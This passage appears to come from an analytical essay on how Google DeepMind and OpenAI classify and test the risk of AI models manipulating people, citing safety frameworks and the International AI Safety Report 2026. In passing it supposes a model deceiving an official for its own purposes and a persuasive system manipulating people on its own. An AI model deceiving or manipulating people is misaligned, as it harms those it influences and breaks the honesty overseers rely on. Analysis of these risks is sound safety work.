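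Google DeepMind has kept the category since then, but in March 2026 it described the manipulation level as "exploratory" (Google DeepMind, 2026), the same word OpenAI uses. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 version lists manipulation under misuse, along with cyberattacks and weapons, and deals with misaligned models separately. The manipulation level is therefore mainly about people who use a model to influence others, while a model that deceives an official for its own purposes would fall under misalignment.

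The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, also discusses manipulation mainly as a form of misuse. It found that in experiments, AI-generated content could be about as effective as human writing at changing beliefs, and that people were already using AI to manipulate others, though not yet widely. The report came out in February, before the results of the contests with debaters, so its comparison with humans now seems to understate how persuasive AI is. Its finding about actual use better indicates how urgent the problem was, because a persuasive system does harm only if someone uses it for that purpose or it acts for that purpose itself.

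Both companies regard the science as immature, but they have responded differently. Google DeepMind tests its models on people and has a threshold at which the results are supposed to affect its decisions. OpenAI has a reason to prefer monitoring, since a trial with volunteers can't reproduce a real influence campaign. But without a threshold, no test result would oblige it to delay a model or add safeguards. A test has little value to a company that hasn't decided how the result would change what it does, just as more information has little value to the planner who would fund the security programme whatever she learned.
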